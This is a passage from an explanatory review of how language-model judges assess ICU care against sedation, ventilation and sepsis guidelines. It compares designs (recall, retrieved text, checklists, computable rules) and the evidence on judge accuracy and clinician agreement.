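| Benzodiazepines for anxiety | Not covered | No recommendation |

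Delirium is acute confusion. Propofol is a fast-acting anaesthetic given into a vein. Dexmedetomidine usually leaves patients easier to wake but can slow the heart. Benzodiazepines, such as midazolam, are an older class of sedative.

### Two strong recommendations

The abstract of *Clinical Practice Guidelines for the Prevention* (Devlin, Skrobik and colleagues, 2018) reports 37 recommendations, three of them strong. The main text labels only two as strong, and the guideline panel's French summary, *Recommandations de Pratiques Cliniques* (2018), also reports two. The 2025 recommendations are all conditional.

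Both strong recommendations concern pain, not sedation. The panel recommends adding a drug such as gabapentin to opioids for nerve pain, based on moderate-certainty evidence. It also recommends against inhaled anaesthetics such as isoflurane for pain during procedures, based on very low-certainty evidence. A judge could easily misapply the second recommendation to continuous sedation with isoflurane, which some ICUs use but the recommendation does not cover.

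None of the 2018 recommendations is based on high-certainty evidence, and only four are based on moderate-certainty evidence. A judge that cites PADIS to call a choice of sedative a serious breach therefore overstates the guideline. The firmest advice is probably in two ungraded good practice statements. One is to assess pain routinely and treat it before considering a sedative, and the other is to screen regularly for delirium with a validated tool.

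### How deep is the sedation?

Nurses usually record sedation depth on the Richmond Agitation-Sedation Scale (RASS), which runs from −5 to +4. A patient at 0 is alert and calm, one at −2 wakes briefly to a voice, and one at −4 responds only to physical stimulation. The 2018 PADIS panel suggests light sedation for ventilated adults, based on low-certainty evidence.

Light sedation has no universally accepted definition. In the trials that Devlin and colleagues reviewed, it meant a RASS of −2 to +1, so a score of −2 meets this definition at its lower limit. But they also write that the 2013 edition's definition, which had the same lower limit, probably described deeper sedation than most ventilated patients need.

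A judge needs sedation scores from the whole day. The reviewed trials measured depth at least every six hours, and the panel warns that a brief daily pause in sedation doesn't justify deep sedation for the rest of the day. If a patient's scores are −4, −4, 0 and −4, the 0 may have been taken during that pause. A judge that used only the best score would count the patient as lightly sedated, despite deep sedation for nearly the whole day.

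RASS measures how a patient responds, but a low score can't show whether the cause is the sedative, a brain injury or another drug. The scale also stops at −5, while brain activity can fall further. The panel considers the bispectral index, a measure based on the brain's electrical activity, more suitable for deep sedation, though many charts won't include it.

The trials provide little evidence that deep sedation is harmful in itself. Light sedation reduced tracheostomies (relative risk 0.57, 95% confidence interval 0.41 to 0.80) but made no clear difference to deaths by 90 days (1.01, 0.80 to 1.27) or to delirium (0.96, 0.80 to 1.16). In a later cohort study, deeper sedation predicted more deaths, but sicker patients may have needed more sedation.

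The panel also reports that light sedation brought extubation, the removal of the breathing tube, forward by 0.77 days, with a confidence interval of −2.04 to −0.50. An interval for a mean difference should normally be centred on the estimate. This one would be if its upper limit were +0.50, so the minus sign on that limit is probably a misprint. If so, the result is consistent with no effect.

### Propofol with a RASS of −4

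Suppose a ventilated patient is on propofol and the nurses record a RASS of −4 at 8 am, noon and 4 pm. These scores are well below the light range. But the panel advises light sedation "unless deeper sedation is clinically indicated" and doesn't list the indications, so whether the patient's sedation followed the guideline depends on the rest of the record.

| What else the record shows | Reasonable verdict |
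|---|---|
| Pneumonia, low ventilator settings, a RASS goal of −1 to 0 | Too deep, because staff missed their own goal |
| The same patient with no goal recorded | A departure from a conditional recommendation, unless the notes give a reason |
| Intracranial pressure of 28 mm Hg | Probably intended, so not a departure |
| A continuous muscle relaxant | RASS is uninterpretable, because the patient cannot move |
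| Severe ARDS, with the patient fighting the ventilator when lighter | Probably intended, but check that someone reviews the need each day |
| Propofol stopped six hours ago | Look for another drug or a brain injury |

The most dangerous mistake would be to overlook the muscle relaxant. A judge given only the RASS score of −4 might advise less propofol, and the patient could then be awake but unable to move or signal.

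A written RASS goal is the best evidence of what the clinician intended. Without one, the judge has to infer the goal from the diagnosis, the drug list and the notes, and should mark it as inferred. If those are missing too, reporting insufficient data, as Oracle allows, would be more honest than a label of "potentially harmful".

The infusion rate helps show whether propofol explains the score. The median dose in the propofol group of A2B, a large British trial, was 22 to 26 mg/kg a day, or about 1 mg/kg an hour. If this patient weighs 70 kg and receives 28 mL an hour of the usual 10 mg/mL solution, the dose is 4 mg/kg an hour, and reducing it is the obvious first step if no one intended deep sedation. At 2 mL an hour, the dose is about 0.3 mg/kg an hour, and a RASS of −4 needs another explanation. Propofol also comes at 20 mg/mL, so a judge that assumes the wrong strength will get the dose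 wrong by a factor of two.

### What deep sedation does to the other checks

Checking whether staff treated pain first requires the times of the pain scores, the first painkiller and the first sedative. If a patient reported pain of 7 out of 10, got propofol at 9 am and had no painkiller until noon, the care clearly departed from the good practice statement. The patient's own report is the reference standard for assessing pain. For patients who can't give one, the panel prefers two behavioural scales, the Behavioral Pain Scale and the Critical-Care Pain Observation Tool (CPOT).

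Neither scale works in an unresponsive patient with a RASS of −4 or below, and the panel knows of no alternative. A CPOT score of 0 therefore doesn't show that the propofol patient is comfortable. The scales are also harder to interpret in patients with brain injuries, who grimace and stiffen less often.

A judge can't fill the gap with heart rate and blood pressure, which the panel accepts only as a reason to assess pain properly. In 11 of 14 studies, one or both rose during painful procedures, but by less than 20%, and vital signs also rose during procedures that shouldn't hurt. A judge can therefore cite a heart rate of 120 when criticizing a failure to check for pain, but not as evidence that the patient was in pain.

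Delirium screens have a similar problem. The usual tools are the Confusion Assessment Method for the ICU (CAM-ICU) and the Intensive Care Delirium Screening Checklist, each of which takes two to five minutes. Many patients with a RASS of −3 are recorded as "unable to assess", which a judge should count as neither a negative screen nor a missed one. Lighter sedation can also affect the result. Across 12,699 assessments, Devlin and colleagues found that a positive screen was 77% likely at a RASS of −2 and 23% likely at −1 or 0.

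Sedatives may cause some of those positive results. In a study of 102 patients, 12 had delirium that cleared within two hours of stopping sedation, and their outcomes were similar to those of patients who never had delirium. The panel therefore advises screening before and after a pause in sedation. But it warns against dismissing delirium in drowsy patients, because other studies link their delirium to worse outcomes too.

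The PADIS good practice statement calls for patients to be assessed for delirium "regularly" without giving an interval. A judge can therefore report that nobody screened for three days, but it has no threshold for deciding whether a single missed shift departs from the guideline. A chart that never mentions delirium is also weak evidence that the patient didn't have it, because nurses and doctors often miss it without a screening tool.

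Mobilisation is the easiest of these to turn into rules. The 2018 panel lists conditions for starting a session, including:

- a heart rate of 60 to 130 beats a minute
- a systolic pressure of 90 to 180 mm Hg or a MAP of 60 to 100 mm Hg
- an oxygen saturation of at least 88%
- an oxygen fraction below 0.6 and a PEEP below 10 cm H2O
- a patient who opens their eyes to a voice.

Being on a ventilator or a vasopressor is not a reason to refuse rehabilitation or mobilization. Serious harm is rare, with 15 events reported in more than 12,200 sessions. The safety limits for starting a session come partly from expert opinion, and the panel wants clinicians to adapt them to the patient. Patients with ARDS on the higher PEEP that other panels suggest would often fall outside these limits.

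The 2025 advice to provide "enhanced" mobilisation is much harder to check. It can mean cycling in bed, or sessions that start earlier, last longer or happen more often than usual, so the judge needs information about that ICU's usual practice. Kimberley Lewis, the update's methodology chair, says in *A Look Behind the PADIS Focused Update* (Setliff, 2025) that the panel avoided the word "early" because not every unit can offer early mobilisation.

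The propofol patient doesn't open their eyes to a voice, so staff can't start mobilising them, assess their pain with the usual scales or screen them for delirium. A judge that flagged the deep sedation and all three omissions would count one decision four times. If the deep sedation was justified, none of the four would be an error.

### Dexmedetomidine or propofol?

The medication record reliably shows which sedative a patient received. A midazolam infusion for routine sedation departs from a conditional recommendation in the 2018 guideline. In nine trials, patients on propofol came off the ventilator 11.6 hours sooner than those on a benzodiazepine. Most benzodiazepine patients in the reviewed trials had continuous infusions, so the evidence is less informative about a single dose. The panel lists alcohol withdrawal among the situations where the role of benzodiazepines still needs study.

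In 2018 the panel treated propofol and dexmedetomidine as equal choices, based on three trials. By 2025 there were 29 trials, and Lewis and colleagues suggest dexmedetomidine "where light sedation and/or a reduction in delirium are of highest priorities". The certainty is moderate. According to the American Association of Critical-Care Nurses' *Key Takeaways From the 2025 Focused Update to the PADIS Guidelines*, the panel judged that less delirium and more time at the target depth outweighed the risk of bradycardia, a slow heart rate. Guideline Central (2025) adds that the advice is conditional because of cost and limited supply in some areas.

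The panel advises considering alternatives to dexmedetomidine for patients who need deep sedation or have a high risk of bradycardia, as UMEM Educational Pearls also notes. Giving propofol to the patient with an intracranial pressure of 28 mm Hg is therefore consistent with the 2025 advice. Giving dexmedetomidine to a patient whose heart rate is already 45 should prompt a warning, even if the goal is light sedation.

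The results of the A2B trial appeared in *JAMA* in 2025, after the update. *Cost-Effectiveness of α2 Agonists for Intravenous Sedation in Patients With Critical Illness* (Morris, Lone and colleagues, 2025) summarises the trial, which randomised 1,437 ventilated adults in 41 UK ICUs and analysed 1,404. It compared propofol with dexmedetomidine and with clonidine, an older drug of the same class. The goal was a RASS of −2 to +1 unless the patient needed deep sedation. A hazard ratio above 1 means earlier extubation than with propofol.

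| | Dexmedetomidine | Clonidine | Propofol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median hours to successful extubation | 136 | 146 | 162 |
| Hazard ratio (95% confidence interval) | 1.09 (0.96–1.25) | 1.05 (0.95–1.17) | Reference |
| Median days in the ICU after randomisation | 11 | 12 | 12 |

Time to extubation and total costs did not differ significantly between the three groups, and delirium rates were similar. Agitation was more common with dexmedetomidine and clonidine, and severe bradycardia was 60% more frequent.

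Timothy Walsh, who led the trial, told CHEST Physician that he would keep propofol as his first-line drug. He saw no benefit from the alternatives, and his nurses know propofol best and feel safest with it.

A2B weakens the case for dexmedetomidine, particularly because delirium is one of the two reasons the panel gives for choosing it. But the trial did not compare dexmedetomidine alone with propofol, because patients in the dexmedetomidine group also received propofol on 77% of days, though at roughly a quarter of the dose. Staff also knew which drug each patient was on. The trial protocol, *Alpha 2 agonists for sedation to produce better outcomes from critical illness*, excluded people with primary brain injury.

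Other research leaves the question open. *A systematic meta review of interventions to prevent and manage delirium* concludes that drugs in dexmedetomidine's class probably reduce delirium compared with placebo, but a clinician choosing a sedative is comparing them with propofol. Morris and colleagues also cite an earlier, larger trial that found dexmedetomidine had no overall effect on deaths but possibly increased them among younger patients.

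A judge can fairly note that using propofol for light sedation departs from the 2025 suggestion, but calling that an error would be hard to justify. For a 40-year-old with a slow heart rate, propofol looks like the better choice.

### The same drug for different purposes

Many PADIS statements concern a drug given for a particular reason, and dexmedetomidine appears in five of them.

| Reason for giving dexmedetomidine | Advice |
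|---|---|
| Sedation on a ventilator, instead of a benzodiazepine | Suggested (2018) |
| Light sedation on a ventilator, instead of propofol | Suggested (2025) |
| Delirium with agitation that prevents weaning from the ventilator | Suggested (2018) |
| Preventing delirium in all patients | Suggested against (2018) |
| Better sleep at night | No recommendation (2018) |

An infusion started at 10 pm could fit several of these rows. The medication record gives the drug, dose and time, but the judge needs a note or an order to determine which row applies. The same problem arises with propofol, which the 2018 panel suggests for sedation but suggests against as a sleep aid.

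The two editions can lead to different verdicts on haloperidol, an antipsychotic. In 2018 the panel suggested not using antipsychotics routinely for delirium. In 2025 Lewis and colleagues were "unable to issue a recommendation for or against", with low certainty. AACN reports that the drugs have little or no effect on outcomes such as length of stay, and that researchers still need to study quiet and agitated delirium separately. A judge using the 2018 text might flag a routine dose, but would have no recommendation to cite if it used the 2025 text.

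Even in 2018 the panel accepted short-term use of antipsychotics for patients with frightening hallucinations or agitation that put them or others at risk. It was more worried about patients who stay on the drug unnecessarily after leaving the hospital. It is probably more useful to check whether anyone reviewed the prescription before discharge than whether the patient received a dose.

The 2025 panel also found too little evidence to recommend for or against benzodiazepines for anxiety. Lewis suspects that doctors often give them for anxiety, and told Setliff that the field is poor at identifying, measuring and treating it. According to AACN, the panel suggests assessing anxiety with a validated tool and considering music or virtual reality.

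The 2018 advice against benzodiazepines for sedation still holds despite the missing recommendation on anxiety, and so does the panel's finding of strong evidence linking these drugs to delirium. If a ventilated patient gets 2 mg of midazolam and the chart doesn't record whether it was for anxiety or sedation, a judge can report the delirium risk but can't determine whether the dose departed from a recommendation.

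## How can guideline text be turned into a verdict?

Each of these checks requires turning a guideline sentence into a verdict on one patient. Developers can do this in four main ways, which differ in how the judge gets the rule and how much of the decision the model makes.

| Design | What the language model receives | What produces the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The guideline's name and the patient's record | The model |
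| Retrieved passages | Extracts from the guideline and the record | The model |
| Checklist | Questions written from the guideline, and the record | A scoring rule applied to the model's answers |
| Computable rules | Clinical notes, with specific questions about them | Software, using the model's answers and the structured data |

The ventilated woman from the ARDSNet example can serve as a test case. She weighs 90 kg but has a predicted body weight of 52.4 kg, so her 450 mL breaths come to 8.6 mL/kg of predicted body weight. Suppose her ARDS is due to COVID-19, her plateau pressure is 28 cm H2O and she has no acidosis. NUM CODEX+ CELIDA's *Ventilation Plan for COVID-19 patients with ARDS* (2022) contains a German recommendation to limit the tidal volume to 6 mL/kg of "standard body weight" and the airway pressure at the end of a breath to 30 cm H2O. The right verdict is therefore that her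 breaths are too large.

### Relying on the model's memory

RealICU's Oracle has to recall the guidelines' contents, since its prompt names them without quoting them. To judge the woman's ventilation this way, a model must recall the limit, the kind of body weight it applies to and the formula for calculating that weight. If it recalls 6 mL/kg but uses her actual weight, it will wrongly judge her ventilation acceptable, and a hurried reader might miss the mistake because the explanation could still cite the right guideline and limit.

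CPGBench, a benchmark published in March 2026 (Tan, Dai and colleagues, *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*), tests models' command of guidelines using 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guidelines in 24 specialties. For each one, a language model wrote a conversation in which a clinician applies the recommendation to a patient.

Eight models then did two tasks. For detection, they read the whole conversation, stated any recommendation they found in it and named the guideline it came from. For adherence, the conversation stopped just before the clinician applied the recommendation, and the models wrote the next reply. GPT-4o judged whether that reply included the recommendation.

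| Model | Detected the recommendation | Named the guideline | Adhered to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 29.7% | 63.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 13.2% | 50.0% |
| GPT-4o | 82.7% | 7.9% | 41.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 79.4% | 5.3% | 21.8% |
| Range across all eight | 71.1–89.6% | 3.6–29.7% | 21.8–63.2% |

Tan and colleagues interpret the difference between detection and adherence as a gap between knowing guidelines and applying them. But in detection, the recommendation is already in the conversation, so a model can find it without having seen the guideline. The adherence scores may also be too harsh, because the models were not instructed to follow guidelines, and a reply that left out the recommendation would count as a failure even if it was sensible to ask the patient another question first.

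A judge's task falls between the two, because the judge is given the action but has to supply the recommendation. The poor scores for naming the guideline are probably the most worrying for a judge that works from memory, because a reviewer doesn't know which document to check if the judge can't reliably name its source.

On 6,632 recommendations where an error could cause severe harm within hours or days, all eight models detected more but adhered less; GPT-5's adherence was 61.3%. These models date from August 2025 or earlier, and current ones may well do better. Surviving Sepsis and ARDSNet are also far better known than most of the 3,418 documents.

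### Supplying the text

The model acting as judge doesn't have to recall a guideline if the prompt includes its wording. Usually a search program divides the guidelines into short passages, finds those most similar to the case and adds them to the prompt. The model then has to extract the rule, find the patient's data and compare the two.

For the woman, the search might return the German recommendation or one from the Surviving Sepsis Campaign's *Guidelines on the Management of Critically Ill Adults with Coronavirus Disease*, which gives a range of 4–8 mL/kg of predicted body weight. Her 450 mL breaths are too large under either recommendation. But if staff had reduced them to 393 mL (7.5 mL/kg), the verdict would depend on which passage the search returned. Neither passage includes the formula for predicted body weight, and the search could easily miss ARDSNet's exception for severe acidosis,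 which is in a different part of the card.

Models can also misapply a rule they have been given. Staniek, Sokolov and Riezler (2025), in *Guideline-Based Medical Reasoning in LLMs*, gave models a worked example and the full rules for SAPS-II, a score of how ill an ICU patient is. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters derived the points for oxygenation correctly only 29% of the time, and its total followed from its own component scores 32% of the time. A much smaller Llama model, fine-tuned on worked cases, got almost everything right.

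Some of those failures may have been formatting problems, because a program had to extract the numbers from the models' answers. Data-use rules also kept Staniek and colleagues from testing the large commercial models.

Lu, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing predictive modeling for respiratory support with LLM-driven guideline adherence*, avoided the search by putting a summary of two guidelines into the prompt. They studied 1,261 ICU stays of patients at high risk of needing a breathing tube. The choice was between high-flow oxygen through the nose and noninvasive ventilation, which usually delivers pressurised air through a mask.

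A treatment-effect model first estimated which option was more likely to keep each patient off a ventilator. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then received:

- that model's recommendation and the 50 features that influenced it most
- the summarised guideline criteria
- recent blood gases, breathing rate and oxygen levels
- clinical notes from the previous 72 hours.

Claude checked the recommendation against the guidelines, made its own recommendation and explained it. Unlike Oracle, Claude had no information from after the decision, so hindsight could not affect its answer.

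Three critical-care physicians reviewed 20 cases that Lu and colleagues had chosen to be varied and challenging. Claude's recommendation was consistent with the guidelines in 19 cases, but overall the physicians agreed with it in only 13. Individually, they agreed in 17, 14 and 15 cases, so part of the gap comes from differences between physicians.

In several cases Claude missed a reason to avoid noninvasive ventilation, such as vomiting blood, altered mental status or right-sided heart failure. This was largely because the summary in the prompt listed when each treatment is appropriate but not when noninvasive ventilation is dangerous. Lu and colleagues left out these contraindications deliberately, because many need a bedside assessment, which they plan to have clinicians do. But a judge that follows an incomplete summary exactly can approve a dangerous treatment and still score 95% for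 guideline agreement.

Patients who received the treatment Claude recommended tended to do better. Among patients for whom Claude recommended high-flow oxygen, 24% of the 188 who received it later needed a ventilator, compared with 53% of the 17 who received noninvasive ventilation instead. The paper's headline figure, a 97% increase in risk, compares those 17 with all 205 patients, including the 17 themselves. The group of 17 is also very small, and doctors may have chosen noninvasive ventilation for patients who looked worse. After adjustment for age, illness and other factors, the odds ratio for needing a ventilator was 0.68 with the recommended treatment (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 1.01).

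### Scoring against a checklist

With a checklist, someone who knows the guideline converts it into questions before the judge sees any patients. The model answers each question from the record, and a fixed rule combines the answers. A checklist for the woman could be:

1. Does the patient meet the criteria for ARDS?
2. What is the predicted body weight, using the formula provided?
3. Is the tidal volume no more than 6 mL/kg of that weight?
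4. Is the plateau pressure no more than 30 cm H2O?
5. If the tidal volume is higher, does the record show severe acidosis or breath stacking?

If the model mistakenly uses her actual weight, it now gives 90 kg as the answer to question 2, where a reviewer can spot the error. The person who writes the questions can still leave out an exception, as happened in the respiratory-support study.

The scoring rule can also hide a serious problem. The woman meets the pressure target but misses the volume target. If the verdict is the share of targets met, she scores 50%, the same as a patient with the right volume and a plateau pressure of 31. A better rule would fail the ventilation on the volume alone unless the answer to question 5 gave a reason for that volume.

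Vague questions produce unreliable answers. In CPGBench, GPT-4o compared one reply with one recommendation and answered yes or no, which amounts to a one-item checklist. Its kappa with human raters was 0.70 for adherence, but Tan and colleagues calculated this without the replies that the raters considered a partial match, about 44% of the sample. GPT-4o answered yes for 43% of these.

In one case, GPT-4o accepted a reply that mentioned only "immunotherapy" when the recommendation was for tebentafusp, a specific immunotherapy for an eye cancer. A model judging ICU decisions would have the same difficulty with a question like "Was the ventilation lung-protective?" Asking whether the ventilation stayed within a numerical limit would leave much less room for partial matches.

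### Running computable rules

A computable guideline expresses a recommendation as conditions that software can test. The coded version of the German recommendation applies to ventilated patients with COVID-19 and ARDS. It divides tidal volume by body weight and compares the result with 6 mL/kg, and it compares plateau pressure with 30 cmH2O.

To write it, the developers had to settle two points that the original sentence leaves open. They interpreted "standard body weight" as the weight from ARDSNet's formula, and "end-inspiratory airway pressure" as plateau pressure. The software would calculate 8.6 mL/kg for the woman and flag her breaths, with the same result every time it ran.

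The greater danger is that the rule never runs. If ARDS is mentioned only in a doctor's note, software that reads only coded diagnoses would treat the recommendation as not applicable to the patient. The rule is also rigid. Applied literally, it flags a breath of 320 mL (6.1 mL/kg), and it has no exception for severe acidosis.

SCCM's *New Interoperable System for Monitoring Clinical Guideline Adherence* (2026) describes a large test of this approach, published that January in *Critical Care Medicine*. The system applied six recommendations, mostly about COVID-19, to 82,000 ICU episodes at five German university hospitals. The developers stored the recommendations separately from the software, so a revised guideline doesn't require new code. They also used a common data format so that the same rules could run at every hospital.

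Seven intensive care physicians at three of the hospitals checked a sample by hand. The system was correct in 97% of cases about whether a recommendation applied and whether clinicians had followed it, compared with 86.6% for the physicians. Their review took 150 hours, while the system can process more than 2,000 patient-days per second.

Most of the physicians' mistakes were oversights in large amounts of ventilator data, where software has an advantage. Some of the others were hardly mistakes, because the tidal volume recommendation gave no formula for body weight. Clinicians use different formulas, so a physician could be marked wrong for a choice the guideline left open. Nearly all of the system's errors came from information it didn't take into account, often because a diagnosis was in free text.

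Falk von Dincklage, one of the developers, told SCCM that when technicians ask questions, it sometimes emerges that half the clinicians meant one thing by a recommendation and half another. His colleague Gregor Lichtner wants guideline panels to write a machine-readable version alongside the text. The sepsis panel would then have to either give a dose at which to add vasopressin or state that there isn't one.

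### Having a language model write the rules

Writing these rules by hand takes a lot of expert time. In *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5 write them instead, using pancreatic and lung cancer guidelines from NICE, the UK's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence. Claude listed the clinical terms in the text, defined relations such as having a symptom or offering a scan, and then combined them into if-then rules in a logic language.

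Three clinicians compared each rule with the original. Most of the pancreatic cancer translations were correct, but only about 55% of the lung cancer ones were. All the examples in Claude's prompt came from the pancreatic cancer material, which may explain part of the difference.

Claude rarely invented anything, but it more often left out details, such as the word "urgent" or the instruction to do a scan before draining the bile duct. Losing the order of two steps would also matter in sepsis care, where clinicians should take blood cultures before giving antibiotics. Some statements, such as one that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to a type of scan, couldn't be turned into rules about a patient.

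Gupta and colleagues also ran the pancreatic cancer rules on 20 written cases, after Claude converted each description into facts. The system produced 59 of the 77 recommendations it should have made and seven that it shouldn't have, for an F1 of 0.825. One recommendation inflates that score because it applied to all 20 patients and the system got it right every time. The system made only 39 of the other 57 recommendations, or 68%.

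Another recommendation applied to seven patients, and the system missed it in all seven. Gupta and colleagues attribute most of the errors to missing or unnecessary patient facts, not to the rules themselves. A failure this consistent is relatively easy to trace and fix, whatever its cause.

Missing data is a more dangerous problem in an ICU. The logic language treats anything absent from the record as false. If nobody had measured the woman's blood gases, a rule with an exception for severe acidosis would treat her as not having it and flag her breaths. An ICU version needs a separate result for "unknown".

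### SEP-1 and the language model that read the notes

SEP-1 is the quality measure for early sepsis care that US hospitals report to the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS). Nguyen, Krishtopaytis and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis*, list its main elements:

- a first lactate measurement, and a repeat
- blood cultures before antibiotics
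- broad-spectrum antibiotics
- a set volume of crystalloid for low blood pressure or high lactate
- vasopressors if shock persists.

Each element of SEP-1 has a time limit, and missing any one that applies can make the whole case fail. Average hospital compliance is about 49%. SEP-1 covers much of the same care as the Surviving Sepsis guideline but is a different standard. For example, a case can pass SEP-1 with less than 30 mL/kg of fluid if a physician documents a reason such as heart failure.

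Reviewers called abstractors work through 63 steps to decide whether a case passes, fails or falls outside the measure. In a study of three hospitals, abstractors agreed on when the time limits start ("time zero") in only 36% of cases, and the kappa for their agreement on whether a case passed was 0.39.

Boussina, Krishnamoorthy and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models for More Efficient Reporting of Hospital Quality Measures*, automated the review at the University of California San Diego. They programmed the 63 steps in Python. The software took test results and drug times from the structured record. When a step depended on the notes, a search program retrieved the six most relevant passages, and a small open model, SOLAR 10.7B, answered the question using CMS's instructions. The software then combined the model's answers with the structured data to assign a category.

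The researchers compared the system with human abstractors on 100 cases from early 2022. Both chose the same category in 90 cases (kappa 0.82, 95% confidence interval 0.71 to 0.92). The abstractors placed 62 cases outside the measure, so only 38 tested whether the system could tell passing care from failing care. The physician who chairs the hospital's sepsis committee reviewed the ten disagreements.

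| Cause of disagreement | Cases | Who was right |
|---|---|---|
| Abstractor missed a sign of organ failure in a kidney or clotting test | 2 | System |
| Different times for the first record of infection | 3 | System in 2, abstractor in 1 |
| Model was too sensitive to mentions of palliative care | 1 | Abstractor |
| Model accepted a delay in blood cultures too readily | 1 | Abstractor |
| System lacked data, such as blood pressure from an arterial catheter | 3 | Abstractor |

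If both were right in the 90 cases where they agreed, the system was right in 94 cases and the abstractors in 96. The physician checked a random tenth of the agreed cases and found no errors. Three of the system's six errors came from missing data, which a better language model would not have fixed. In one clear misreading, the model took palliative radiotherapy as a sign that the patient was receiving only comfort care.

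The San Diego group later used a similar system to give emergency physicians feedback on their sepsis care in a randomised trial of 66 physicians and 301 patients. *Medical Record Abstraction for Quality Improvement in Sepsis Care Using Artificial Intelligence* (Boussina, Allison and colleagues, 2026) reports 92% agreement between the system and expert reviewers. The reviewers appear to have checked the system's answers, which is an easier test than comparing those answers with independent labels.

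SEP-1 compliance was 82.9% among physicians who received feedback soon after each patient left and 70.1% among the rest. Most of the gain came from the fluid requirement, which physicians missed in 1.7% of cases with feedback and 13.2% without. But the share of patients who got 30 mL/kg of fluid differed much less (74.0% and 66.7%), and the difference was not statistically significant. Some physicians had probably become better at documenting why they gave less. The system can confirm that a physician wrote down a reason, but SEP-1 has no step for judging whether the reason was good.

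### What a reviewer can inspect

To check a verdict, a reviewer needs to know which rule the judge applied, what data it used and why it reached that conclusion.

| Design | Rule applied | Data used | Reason for the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | Only what the model reports | Only what the model mentions | The model's explanation |
| Retrieved passages | The passages, but not always which one decided the case | Only what the model mentions | An explanation that a reviewer can compare with the text |
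| Checklist | The written questions | The answer to each question, with evidence if the prompt requires it | The failed items and the scoring rule |
| Computable rules | The code and its version | Each value and time, plus the model's answers about the notes | The conditions that the patient did or didn't meet |

A model's explanation is weak evidence of how it reached its verdict. Staniek and colleagues caution that even a correct written derivation doesn't prove the model used it. In the respiratory-support study, the prompt required Claude to cite the relevant guideline statements, yet the physicians found incorrect reasoning in four of the 20 cases.

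When computable rules produce a verdict, the conditions listed for it are the ones that determined it. CELIDA also publishes the original wording of its recommendations and documents how it mapped them to hospital data, so a clinician can check the translation. The San Diego system lets reviewers see and change each element of the SEP-1 assessment.

The model's reading of the notes is the step that remains hard to inspect, so the system should save the sentence behind each answer. For the woman, the saved record would include her height and sex, the 52.4 kg predicted weight, the 450 mL breath and when staff recorded it, the limit of 6 mL/kg, her latest pH and the sentence that mentions ARDS. If the height turned out to be wrong, a reviewer could correct it and run the rule again.

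## How often are the judges right?

To measure how often a judge is right, researchers have to compare its verdicts with correct ones. ICU specialists often disagree about which verdict is correct, and when they do, a judge can't agree with all of them.

### How far ICU specialists agree

*The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* (Sylolypavan, Sleeman and colleagues, 2023) analyses data from 11 consultants at a Glasgow hospital. Each consultant graded the same 60 ICU patient records by how ill the patient was, from A (relatively stable) to E (severe cardiovascular instability). Each record gave six values, including heart rate, MAP and norepinephrine dose. The consultants' agreement was only fair, with a Fleiss' kappa (a version of kappa for more than two raters) of 0.383.

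One consultant put 3% of the records in the middle grade, and another put 37% there. Sylolypavan and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each consultant's grades and ran all eleven on 2,600 records from another database. The average kappa between pairs of classifiers was 0.255, so a judge that looks accurate against one consultant could look much worse against another. The researchers also found no sign of a "super expert" whose grades should overrule the rest, though this evidence is indirect because the anonymous data didn't show which consultants were senior.

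These consultants graded illness from a snapshot and did not rate treatments. The RealICU physicians rated treatments and agreed much more closely, but they had read the record of the whole stay, including how it ended.

Klug, Burger and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical Large Language Models in Intensive Care Medicine*, had eight ICU specialists at a Swiss university hospital assess advice from Meditron-3, an open medical model with 70 billion parameters. The specialists wrote 200 clinical questions, and the model answered each twice. For each question, the specialists chose the better answer and rated it from 1 to 5 on ten qualities. Alignment with guidelines averaged 3.33, compared with 4.10 for clarity and 3.06 for relevance and completeness.

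The specialists' agreement on which answer was better was again only fair (Fleiss' kappa 0.301, 95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.38). This is less worrying because two answers from the same model may often be about equally good. But guideline alignment scores were also lower on questions where the raters disagreed more (correlation −0.433). Some specialists may have missed a real departure from a guideline, or the guideline may have left room for both views.

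A judge can agree with a consensus more closely than individual doctors agree with each other, because combining several opinions removes some of their quirks. But almost perfect agreement with clinicians on ICU decisions may partly reflect how the researchers chose the cases and whether they dropped disputed ones, as Shen and colleagues did with 13.3% of red-flag labels.

### Planting errors in correct records

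Ghafouri avoided the problem of disagreement by planting known errors in correct records. Two AI agents attempted 315 tasks in MedAgentBench, a benchmark with a simulated health-record system, and Ghafouri kept the runs that passed both the benchmark's grader and a stricter rule-based checker. Ghafouri added scripted runs to fill the gaps, mainly for drug orders, bringing the total to 193 correct records.

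Copying these records and introducing one error into each copy produced 416 faulty records with eight types of error. Six open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, then judged the faulty and correct records separately. Ghafouri's main measure is paired discrimination:

paired discrimination = share of faulty records flagged − share of their correct twins flagged

A judge that flags 90 of 100 faulty records and 15 of their 100 correct counterparts scores 0.75. One that flags every record scores 0, even though it catches every error.

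The score depended heavily on how much of the record the judge received. The table gives averages for the six judges when prompted to examine each step.

| What the judge received | Discrimination, error leaves the final answer unchanged | Discrimination, error changes the final answer | Correct records flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and final answer | −0.01 | 0.00 | 54% |
| Also the agent's actions | 0.46 | 0.16 | 39% |
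| Also the system's responses | 0.81 | 0.68 | 7% |
| Also the agent's reasoning | 0.81 | 0.59 | 6% |

When the judges saw only the final answer, they did no better than chance, even on errors that changed that answer, and they flagged more than half of the correct records. Showing the judges the system's responses, such as the laboratory values the agent had requested, reduced false alarms the most. A judge of ICU decisions likewise needs the blood gas results themselves, because a summary may be wrong.

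With the full record, paired discrimination across all the errors was 0.75 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.80). Including the agent's reasoning didn't improve overall discrimination, and it lowered discrimination on misreported values by 0.18, perhaps because the reasoning can repeat the wrong value. Changing the judges' instructions affected discrimination much less than changing the evidence they saw.

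### Which errors the judges missed

The next table shows the percentage of faulty records that the judges and the rule-based checker flagged, with the full record available.

| Planted error | Records | Average judge | Majority of judges | Rule checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
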